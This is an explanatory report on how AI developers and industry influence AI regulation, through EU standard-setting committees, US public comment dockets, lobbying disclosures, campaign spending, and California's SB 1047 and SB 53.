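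The EU code will probably be another starting point. In *Bias baked in*, an early 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a standards expert from a non-profit called the code "standards-light" and expected it to "set the tone" for later rules. If the expert is right, the concessions developers won in the code could outlast it.

### Why a few people do most of the writing

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. Companies cover these costs for their employees, who attend the meetings as part of their job, while academics and campaigners often have to find the money and time elsewhere. The non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents, and found that some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the procedures by heart.

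An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and that "maximum five" wrote the standards. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a committee with balanced membership could still produce a text that company employees mostly wrote.

Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that companies with an existing internal policy can submit it and so "set the frame". Everyone else then has to argue for changes to a finished document.

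Large companies can also join the national body of every country where they have an office. One expert had seen people from seven countries support the same view, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so they cannot simply vote for what their employer wants. But they help to form that position, and another expert said they can still influence a meeting by supporting the position half-heartedly or asking a question at the right moment.

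EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The EU helps pay for their work, but they have no vote. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, which gives it much more influence than attending meetings would.

### How many members come from industry?

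Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones.

The campaign group compiled the list mostly by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whose membership was clear from other users' posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It could not confirm every name. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their role, since a seat on the committee helps them find clients, although the group saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to do so. Several insiders nevertheless told the group that the list seemed accurate.

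In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission wrote that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, industry's share could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. But the Commission acknowledged the group's main finding, that industry had a majority, and called this a "functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need industry's input.

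Thirteen months later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Both counts could be correct. A consultant might well tick "independent", and if all 24 consultants on the campaign group's list had done so, the companies' share of that list would be only 38%. Industry members may also have been less likely to answer a questionnaire from a task group chaired by a trade unionist. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that only participants can use.

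The disagreement is therefore largely about consultants, who do not have to publicly disclose whose interests they represent. A consultant who advises hospitals on buying AI and one whom Microsoft pays to attend would look the same in either count.

Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 30 of the 52 members listed in the Netherlands came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, industry had more than half of the 89 seats and civil society had two. Industry also had a majority in France.

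### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt by industry to influence the standards involves ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage AI. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told the campaign group that large US technology companies pushed hard to use it for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the corresponding European project.

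But ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said the ISO definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 then went through it line by line, keeping what fitted European law and changing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

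The companies had written the starting text in this case, but it was not adopted unchanged. Officials could identify the problem by comparing two definitions, without any inside knowledge of AI. They would find it much harder to notice that almost every system passes a test that sounds strict.

International standards can also weaken European ones in less visible ways. Many ISO standards for AI contain recommendations where the Act needs requirements. The expert blamed industry lobbying for this, saying that "requirements cost industry a lot of money". In late 2024, more than a third of the standards in JTC 21's programme closely resembled international ones.

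### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

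The European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but resisted most of the demands for openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The Commission added that applying its own conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

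That is a good argument against banning companies from the committee, but not against disclosing which experts work for them. The Commission said the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. An official who relied on the platform could not tell whether support from seven countries came from seven organisations or one.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained. She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed their work meaningfully before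 approving it. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

### Should the Commission write the contested standards itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have both taken part in AI standard-setting. They propose dividing the work between standards bodies and the Commission, as the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* explains. Standards bodies would keep the work they do well, such as making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take over standards on which providers' interests conflict with other people's, or which attract serious political disagreement. It would develop these through a more open and participatory process and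 issue them as "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself under Article 41 of the AI Act.

AI standards involve both technical questions and value judgements. Engineers can say how to measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but not how large a difference the law should tolerate. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes a dilemma for standards bodies, which can either settle the value judgements themselves, without much legitimacy, or seek a consensus that may be impossible. The Commission defends industry's majority as a functional feature, which is a reasonable defence for choosing how to measure a difference but a poor one for deciding how much of it to allow.

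The main objection is that the Commission may not know enough to write good specifications. Davis and Schmidt note that lawmakers rely on standards bodies partly because those bodies have technical expertise and can adapt faster. An official without that expertise may write a test that does not work, or ask companies for help and recreate the original problem in a less formal setting.

The European Commission says it has the expertise to review the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and how the drafts fitted together. This is encouraging, but finding faults in a draft is easier than writing one. The Commission could appoint outside experts to write the standards, as it did for the EU code, though they would still depend on companies for some facts. Appointing them would at least make clear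 who was responsible for the value judgements.

In the same reply, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review, and it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

### The standards in late 2026

JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

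Work on the subjects that most worry Yeung and Shaw was among the slowest. In November 2025, the quality management draft was already out for public comment, while the working group on bias was still hoping to have a working draft by December.

The July 2026 amendments, which postponed the high-risk duties, give companies more time to wait for the remaining standards. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct evidence of intent, and a real disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001 would have taken time to resolve anyway. The delay is probably hardest on small companies, which have fewer people to work out what the Act requires without a standard.

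## Do companies supply most of the evidence in US public comments on AI?

No, if evidence means the sources that commenters cite. Companies submit more of the substantial comments than any other single group, but at equal length their comments contain less than half as many citations as those from universities or civil society. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer's main advantage is knowledge that, unlike a citation, nobody outside the company can look up. Research on other US industries also suggests that companies do much of their persuading outside public comments.

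### Notice and comment

US federal agencies make most binding rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone and considers them before issuing the final rule. Courts can then review whether the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record (Fan and Yao, 2026, *Who Gets Heeded?*), and they expect it to respond to significant comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026, *DOCKET*). A comment is therefore partly advice to officials and partly preparation for a possible lawsuit.

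In a request for information, which comes earlier, an agency asks questions instead of proposing text. Agencies typically issue these requests before they have done much research of their own, according to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*, so this is when they depend most on what commenters tell them. But there is no draft yet, so outsiders can't later compare versions to see what a comment changed. A prominent example is the White House's request in early 2025 for ideas for its AI Action Plan, which is a policy plan rather than a rule. The federal research office NITRD published 10,068 responses.

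The law also exempts many government decisions from notice and comment. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) lists interpretive rules, general statements of policy, contracts and military matters among the exceptions, and an agency can skip the procedure for "good cause". These exceptions matter for AI because agencies have often issued guidance, white papers and reports after taking comments on AI.

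### Counting citations in 2,664 comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who supplies evidence to US officials. The researchers searched the government's official journal for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. A docket is the file in which an agency collects the documents and comments on one matter. The 40 dockets came from 10 agencies and included both proposed rules and requests for information.

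These dockets attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of those removed, and most of the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed near-identical comments, files without readable text and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. The sample therefore represents substantial submissions, not public opinion. At least one of the regressions covers only 26 dockets, perhaps because the others had no comments left after the exclusions.

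Leaving out mass campaigns is reasonable for a study of evidence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes about 1,000 campaigns on 21 proposed Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. The agency responded to most of the comments procedurally, but the campaigns did not lead to substantive changes.

The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check its work, they marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. Depending on the type of citation, 80% to 82% of the model's extractions were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations marked by hand. The model made a fair number of mistakes, but they would distort a comparison between groups only if they affected some groups more than others. It did about equally well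 on links and on footnotes and references, so differences in citation style probably didn't matter much.

The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into four categories. Just over half were to websites, about a fifth each to research articles and government documents, and 6% to legal sources. They also sorted commenters into six groups, mostly by looking up each organisation's main economic activity.

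The study compares the groups using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot from case to case. The model estimates how many citations each group's comments contain compared with business comments, after allowing for the comment's length, the organisation's habits and the docket it was responding to.

### What each group cited

The results are rate ratios, which divide one group's expected citation count by another's. The model predicts about 4.0 citations in a business comment of typical length. The ratio of civil society to business is 2.32, so the model predicts about 9.3 citations (4.0 × 2.32) in a civil society comment of the same length. The ratio for universities is 2.40, which gives about 9.6.

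| Group, compared with business | All citations | Websites | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.42 | 7.84 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 2.52 | 3.47 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.61 | 5.56 | 3.33 | 2.78 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 2.13 | 3.05 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

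Some of these ratios are imprecise. For all university citations, the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 1.74 to 3.32, and universities differ reliably from businesses only on research. But the overall gap between businesses and each of the other groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

Businesses mostly cited websites in their comments. For every 100 websites, they cited an estimated 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources and twice as many government documents as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest this reflects a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal arguments. If so, looking only at business comments understates how well industry as a whole documents its case.

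Industry, counting both businesses and trade associations, made 31% of organisations' references to research works. Of the 3,812 references, businesses made 748, trade associations 443, civil society 1,302 and universities 1,146.

### Citing one's own work

Some commenters also cited evidence they had produced themselves. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in this self-citation, although they had expected more of it from industry because earlier public health research had found that pattern. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, as did many comments from other groups. Of all 3,817 self-citations, 54.8% came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

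When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure rests on 75 of only 117 citations, and posting preprints is normal in AI research, so it is weak evidence that companies were slipping unreviewed claims into the record. Preprints made up 41.9% of all research citations, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they used them.

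Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, don't support the claim in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research. The method detects self-citation more reliably in research articles than on websites, so it may miss some of what companies cite from their own blogs and reports. This makes the ranking uncertain but doesn't justify reversing it.

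### Is this evidence against information capture?

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, the overload that Wagner described. They are right about citations, because companies are not overwhelming these agencies with academic literature that nobody else can match.

However, comparing comments of equal length leaves out much of the volume that worried Wagner. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, which is also the ratio of university to business citations at equal length. A company that writes twice as much as a university would therefore supply about as many citations, but give the official twice as many pages to read. Tran and colleagues also left out appended reports because they wanted to know what commenters cited directly, though a long technical appendix could itself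 overload an agency.

A more serious problem with counting citations is that a frontier developer often has no source to cite for what it knows best. Suppose a developer comments that a proposed test would delay each release by six weeks, an uncited figure from its own engineers. A university could reply with ten articles on model testing, none of which gives the true delay. The university would have ten citations and the developer none, but the official still could not tell whether six weeks was right. Few citations from developers could therefore result from expertise asymmetry rather than be evidence against it.

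A company may also cite few sources because it has little to say. In papers sent to German ministries about the EU code, Google and Microsoft objected to costs without giving any figures. Citation counts don't show whether a company is sharing inside knowledge or only making assertions, and officials should treat the two differently. A better test would be to identify which uncited factual claims in each comment an outsider could check.

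The websites category could also group together very different kinds of evidence. Frontier developers publish many of their safety policies and test results on their own sites, so a link to the only available results for a new model could fall in the same category as a link to a marketing page. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what most of the websites contain.

The "business" category is also much broader than frontier developers. It can include banks, hospitals and small software firms, most of which have never trained a frontier model and have no special knowledge of one. An average across the whole category is therefore weak evidence about the few companies that develop frontier models.

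Civil society may be less separate from business than the table implies. The economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that when a US company funds a non-profit, the non-profit's comments resemble the company's more than other non-profits' comments do. When a company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments. This research was not about AI, and many groups that comment on AI take no money from developers. But an official who receives the same point from a company and a charity should find out whether the company funds the charity.

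Tran and colleagues call civil society commenters "honest brokers" because these groups cite a variety of sources. The term comes from science policy and describes experts who widen the range of options that decision-makers consider. The label seems too generous, since a campaign group can cite research, laws and government reports that all support the same demand. The study did not record what commenters asked for, so it can't show whether they widened decision-makers' options.

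Officials seem to value evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But many of the AI dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to check for the effect of a citation. In *Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird examined whether comments on one major EPA rule changed the research that the agency cited in its impact analysis. The same method could work for AI later.

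### Do comments change rules?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known study to find a business advantage. It examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with the share of comments that came from business. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

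Wagner tested her concerns by studying the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found that industry supplied about 81% of the comments and public interest groups supplied 4%. Changes made after the comment period favoured industry by four to one.

Industry's comments outnumbered those of public interest groups by about twenty to one, so its advantage in changes to the rules was much smaller than its advantage in volume. Officials may have done more than count comments, or the proposals may have already suited industry, leaving it less to ask for. The EPA comments were much more one-sided than those in the AI dockets, where businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 substantial comments. A pollution limit for one industry imposes large costs on a few companies, while a general question about AI draws comments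 from many kinds of people. If a US agency proposed a binding rule on AI, such as how frontier developers must secure their models, the comments might be more one-sided, like those the EPA received.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that agencies act on most of the comments they read. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response, according to summaries by Tran and colleagues and by Fan and Yao. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that acknowledging a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court while still doing what it wants.

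This explanation fits an older result in the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed policy in response. They made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, more often when commenters wanted clearer wording than when they wanted a different policy.

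So a company may have had very little influence on a final rule even if the agency cites it twenty times there. Still, a third of citations came with a change. Agencies may have planned some of these changes anyway, but one changed sentence can be worth a lot to a developer.

Fan and Yao looked at individual obligations in EPA rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties. Of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, 69.0% changed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But the difference was smaller when comparing obligations within the same rulemaking, and it could have been due to chance. Most of the obligations the EPA revised had received no comments.

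That last finding is weaker than it looks. More than half of the comments in Fan and Yao's full collection consisted only of attachments, but the researchers recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments for an analysis of 70,075 comments. Organisations often submit their detailed arguments as PDFs. Long company submissions missing from the analysis may have addressed some of the obligations that seemed to change without a comment.

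Spangher and colleagues reach a more favourable view of comments. They collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Agencies fully agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to and partly agreed with another 11%. When the researchers matched comments to provisions that the agency had added to a final rule, a language model classified 26% of the matches as direct adoption of the commenter's wording. For provisions that the agency had modified, the figure was 11%.

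These percentages describe matched comments, which were chosen for their similarity to the final text, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary comment's chances of influencing a rule. They do not really conflict with Love's result, because most comments may achieve nothing even though agencies borrow heavily from a few when they rewrite a rule. The few that contain a ready-made provision in suitable legal language probably come disproportionately from people who can afford to draft one.

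### The AI Action Plan

For AI, the closest thing to a study of influence is *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), which compared public comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan with the finished plan. It used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

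This pattern would be expected whether or not companies had shaped the plan. In its request for information, the administration had already said that the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. It had chosen its direction before it received any responses, and companies had good reason to answer in the same terms.

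Overlap between the topics in a comment and those in the government's plan also doesn't show that the comment influenced the plan. A developer can write about security to ask for government help against foreign spies, while a safety campaigner can write about it to ask for compulsory testing. To show company influence, a researcher would need to find specific proposals that appeared in company responses, were absent from earlier government statements and then appeared in the plan.

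### Before and after the comment period

Comments are only the public part of the process. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, the air pollution study, reports that industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the EPA per rule before the agency published a proposal, while public interest groups had 0.7. The EU's first provider workshop also took place before the first draft of the code existed. An official who hears mostly from industry may write a proposal that already reflects industry's view of what is feasible. A later study of comments would then find few changes to attribute to industry.

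Companies can also lobby near the end of the rulemaking process, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This lobbying can change the final text after the comment period has closed, so a university that filed a carefully sourced comment months earlier may get no chance to answer a new claim about cost.

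## What do lobbying records show about American AI safety laws?

Lobbying records show which companies lobbied, the general topics and how much they spent in total. They almost never show what wording a company asked for, so they cannot connect a developer to a particular clause. Published letters and successive versions of a bill are better evidence. In California and New York, they show that legislators weakened bills after developers objected, mostly to enforcement, cost and overlap with other laws. Legislators could assess most of these objections without access to a company's internal information.

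### What each register contains

| Register | Topics | Money | Contacts | Position papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Broad issue codes and short descriptions, often with bill numbers | One total per quarter | Chambers of Congress and agencies, without officials' names | None |
| California | Bill numbers and agency proceedings | Totals per quarter | Agencies, but no list of meetings with legislators | None |
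| New York | Bill numbers | Pay and expenses, every two months | Officials or offices lobbied | None |
| EU | Main laws and policies of interest | A yearly estimate, in a band | EU institutions separately publish many senior-level meetings | None required |
| Germany | Specific legislative aims | A yearly figure, in a €10,000 band | Recipients of each paper | Main papers published |

In all five systems, outside lobbyists have to name their clients, but a company can usually keep the arguments of a firm it hires private.

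Germany's lobbying register comes closest to recording what a company wanted. Google's entry in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists eight lobbyists and 19 legislative aims. One aim is to stop Germany from adding national security rules that could exclude cloud providers from outside Europe. The entry links to a four-page paper on this aim and gives its recipients and the date Google sent it, 12 March 2025. The position papers on the EU code became public through the same register. But even Google's entry gives only one spending figure for all of the company's lobbying in Germany, between €1,190,001 and €1,200,000 for 2024.

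### One filing, 16 topics and one total

Anthropic (2026) declared $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses in its federal report for the first quarter of 2026. It listed 16 topics under the "computer industry" code, including export controls, energy infrastructure, health care, military procurement, a children's online safety bill and funding for the Census Bureau. "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" seems the closest to frontier safety rules. The company repeated all 16 topics under "science/technology" and 11 of them under "defense", listing the same seven lobbyists each time.

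The filing does not break down spending by topic. The average is $97,500 per topic, but Anthropic may have spent most of the money on its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, or on chip exports. The filing also does not show whether the company supported or opposed any of the bills listed.

Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) has more detail, with seven issue codes and 25 topics under the first of them. But it describes many of the bills only as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds little to a title like the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. The entry for the AI National Security Safeguards Act has no bill number, perhaps because nobody had introduced the bill yet. If so, Anthropic was discussing it before the public could read any version, and a later comparison of versions would not show anything the company achieved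 at that stage.

Other filings are vaguer. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 declares $890,000 but doesn't name a bill. It lists its topics as "artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and, under another code, privacy.

The filings give some information about expertise because lobbyists must declare certain past government jobs. Three of the seven lobbyists on Anthropic's first-quarter report declared such jobs. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate, one had worked for several members of Congress and at the Defense Department, and one had worked for a House committee. They know how a bill becomes law and whom to call, which is a different advantage from knowing how a model behaves. The form does not cover technical training, so it cannot show whether engineers also briefed officials.

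### Federal lobbying in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than the largest technology companies, but their spending has grown much faster. The first-quarter figures below come from Fortune (2026), and most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The two developers spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

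| Company | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $8.0m | $7.1m | $5.99m |
| Alphabet | About $3.7m | $4.13m | $3.57m (Google only) |
| Anthropic | $0.36m | $1.56m | $1.97m |
| OpenAI | $0.56m | $1.02m | $1.2m |

Microsoft spent $2.69 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but not necessarily to influence safety laws. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its models offline and had to negotiate. Any company in that position would have spent heavily on lobbying, whatever it thought about safety testing.

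Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter.

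That total does not fit the second-quarter figures above. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Anthropic and OpenAI together reported $3.17 million, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the three companies reported at most about $5.1 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure is meant to include those fees already, so adding them would count some money twice.

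Spending by trade groups is harder to attribute to individual companies. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. An association reports its own lobbying but not which member wanted a particular argument made, so a developer can praise a bill in public while belonging to a group that opposes it.

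Estimates for AI as a whole are larger and less precise. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 lobbyists on AI issues that year, enough to rank AI fourth among lobbying topics. Many of them probably worked for companies that use AI or build data centres, and had no interest in how OpenAI tests its models.

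Adding up developers' spending is also misleading, because they don't all want the same thing. Anthropic has spent tens of millions of dollars supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules, so a campaigner was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Campaign money

Most of that money went to election campaigns, so it does not appear in the lobbying totals. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a rival group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. Anthropic's donations had reached $40 million by September, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). That is about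 eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

Anthropic also has a smaller committee that can give directly to candidates. Its employees fund it voluntarily and can each legally give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Campaign money can affect a safety law without anyone discussing its text. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. According to Earle, Anthropic-affiliated groups spent $10 million supporting him, while Leading the Future, which has links to OpenAI, attacked him. Bores lost, and other legislators may now hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, however much they know about AI.

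### SB 1047: a developer's requests and the amendments

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage.

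Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July, offering to support the bill if he amended it. The letter is public, so readers can compare the company's requests with the amendments Wiener accepted in August.

| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Drop the proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though a board kept some of its functions |
| Sharply limit penalties before any harm has happened | Partly granted: the state could seek fines only after harm or when there was an imminent threat |
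| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Granted |
| Remove the duty on computing providers to check customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model | Refused |

The evidence of influence here is stronger than timing alone. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

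Anthropic mainly argued that the science of AI safety was too new for a state agency to prescribe methods. It preferred to let companies try different approaches and hold them responsible if the result was a catastrophe. The argument about the science is a technical claim, and legislators could check it fairly well by asking academics whether they agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which academics did not. The preference for holding companies responsible afterwards is a judgement about law and incentives. It has an obvious weakness, since a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

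The request for fewer penalties before harm occurs served Anthropic's interest, so it deserves less weight than the later statement that what remained of the bill was worth having.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August. Its letter argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety, given the implications for national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. A constitutional lawyer could assess OpenAI's claim about federal authority, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else could verify its claim about competition in advance.

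Meta concentrated on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It objected that a developer cannot control what others do with such a model and should not be liable for it. The claim about control is true and easy to check, since outside researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards from downloaded models. Wiener had already accepted a version of it by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta also warned that liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. Because this claim depends on companies' future plans, outsiders could test it only by seeing what companies did after the bill passed.

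Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This technical objection supports a broader law, whereas most of the companies opposing the bill wanted a narrower one or none. So although the veto suited OpenAI and Meta, it does not show that their arguments persuaded him.

### SB 53 and the expert working group

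On the day of the veto, Newsom announced he would take advice from outside experts. Three people led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took public comments through an online form until 8 April, and published its final report in June.

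The leaders were independent of the large frontier developers, but Li was not a neutral choice. She had publicly opposed SB 1047 and recently founded an AI company, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Still, her views on regulation were public before Newsom chose her, and her direct financial interest was small because rules on the largest developers were unlikely to apply to World Labs.

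The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended more disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party checks. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed its own evidence of harm, to explain why outsiders should be able to verify what companies say. The group treated expertise asymmetry as a reason for disclosure rather than a reason to leave the subject to developers.

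Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added transparency duties that drew on the report, and Newsom signed the bill in September. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

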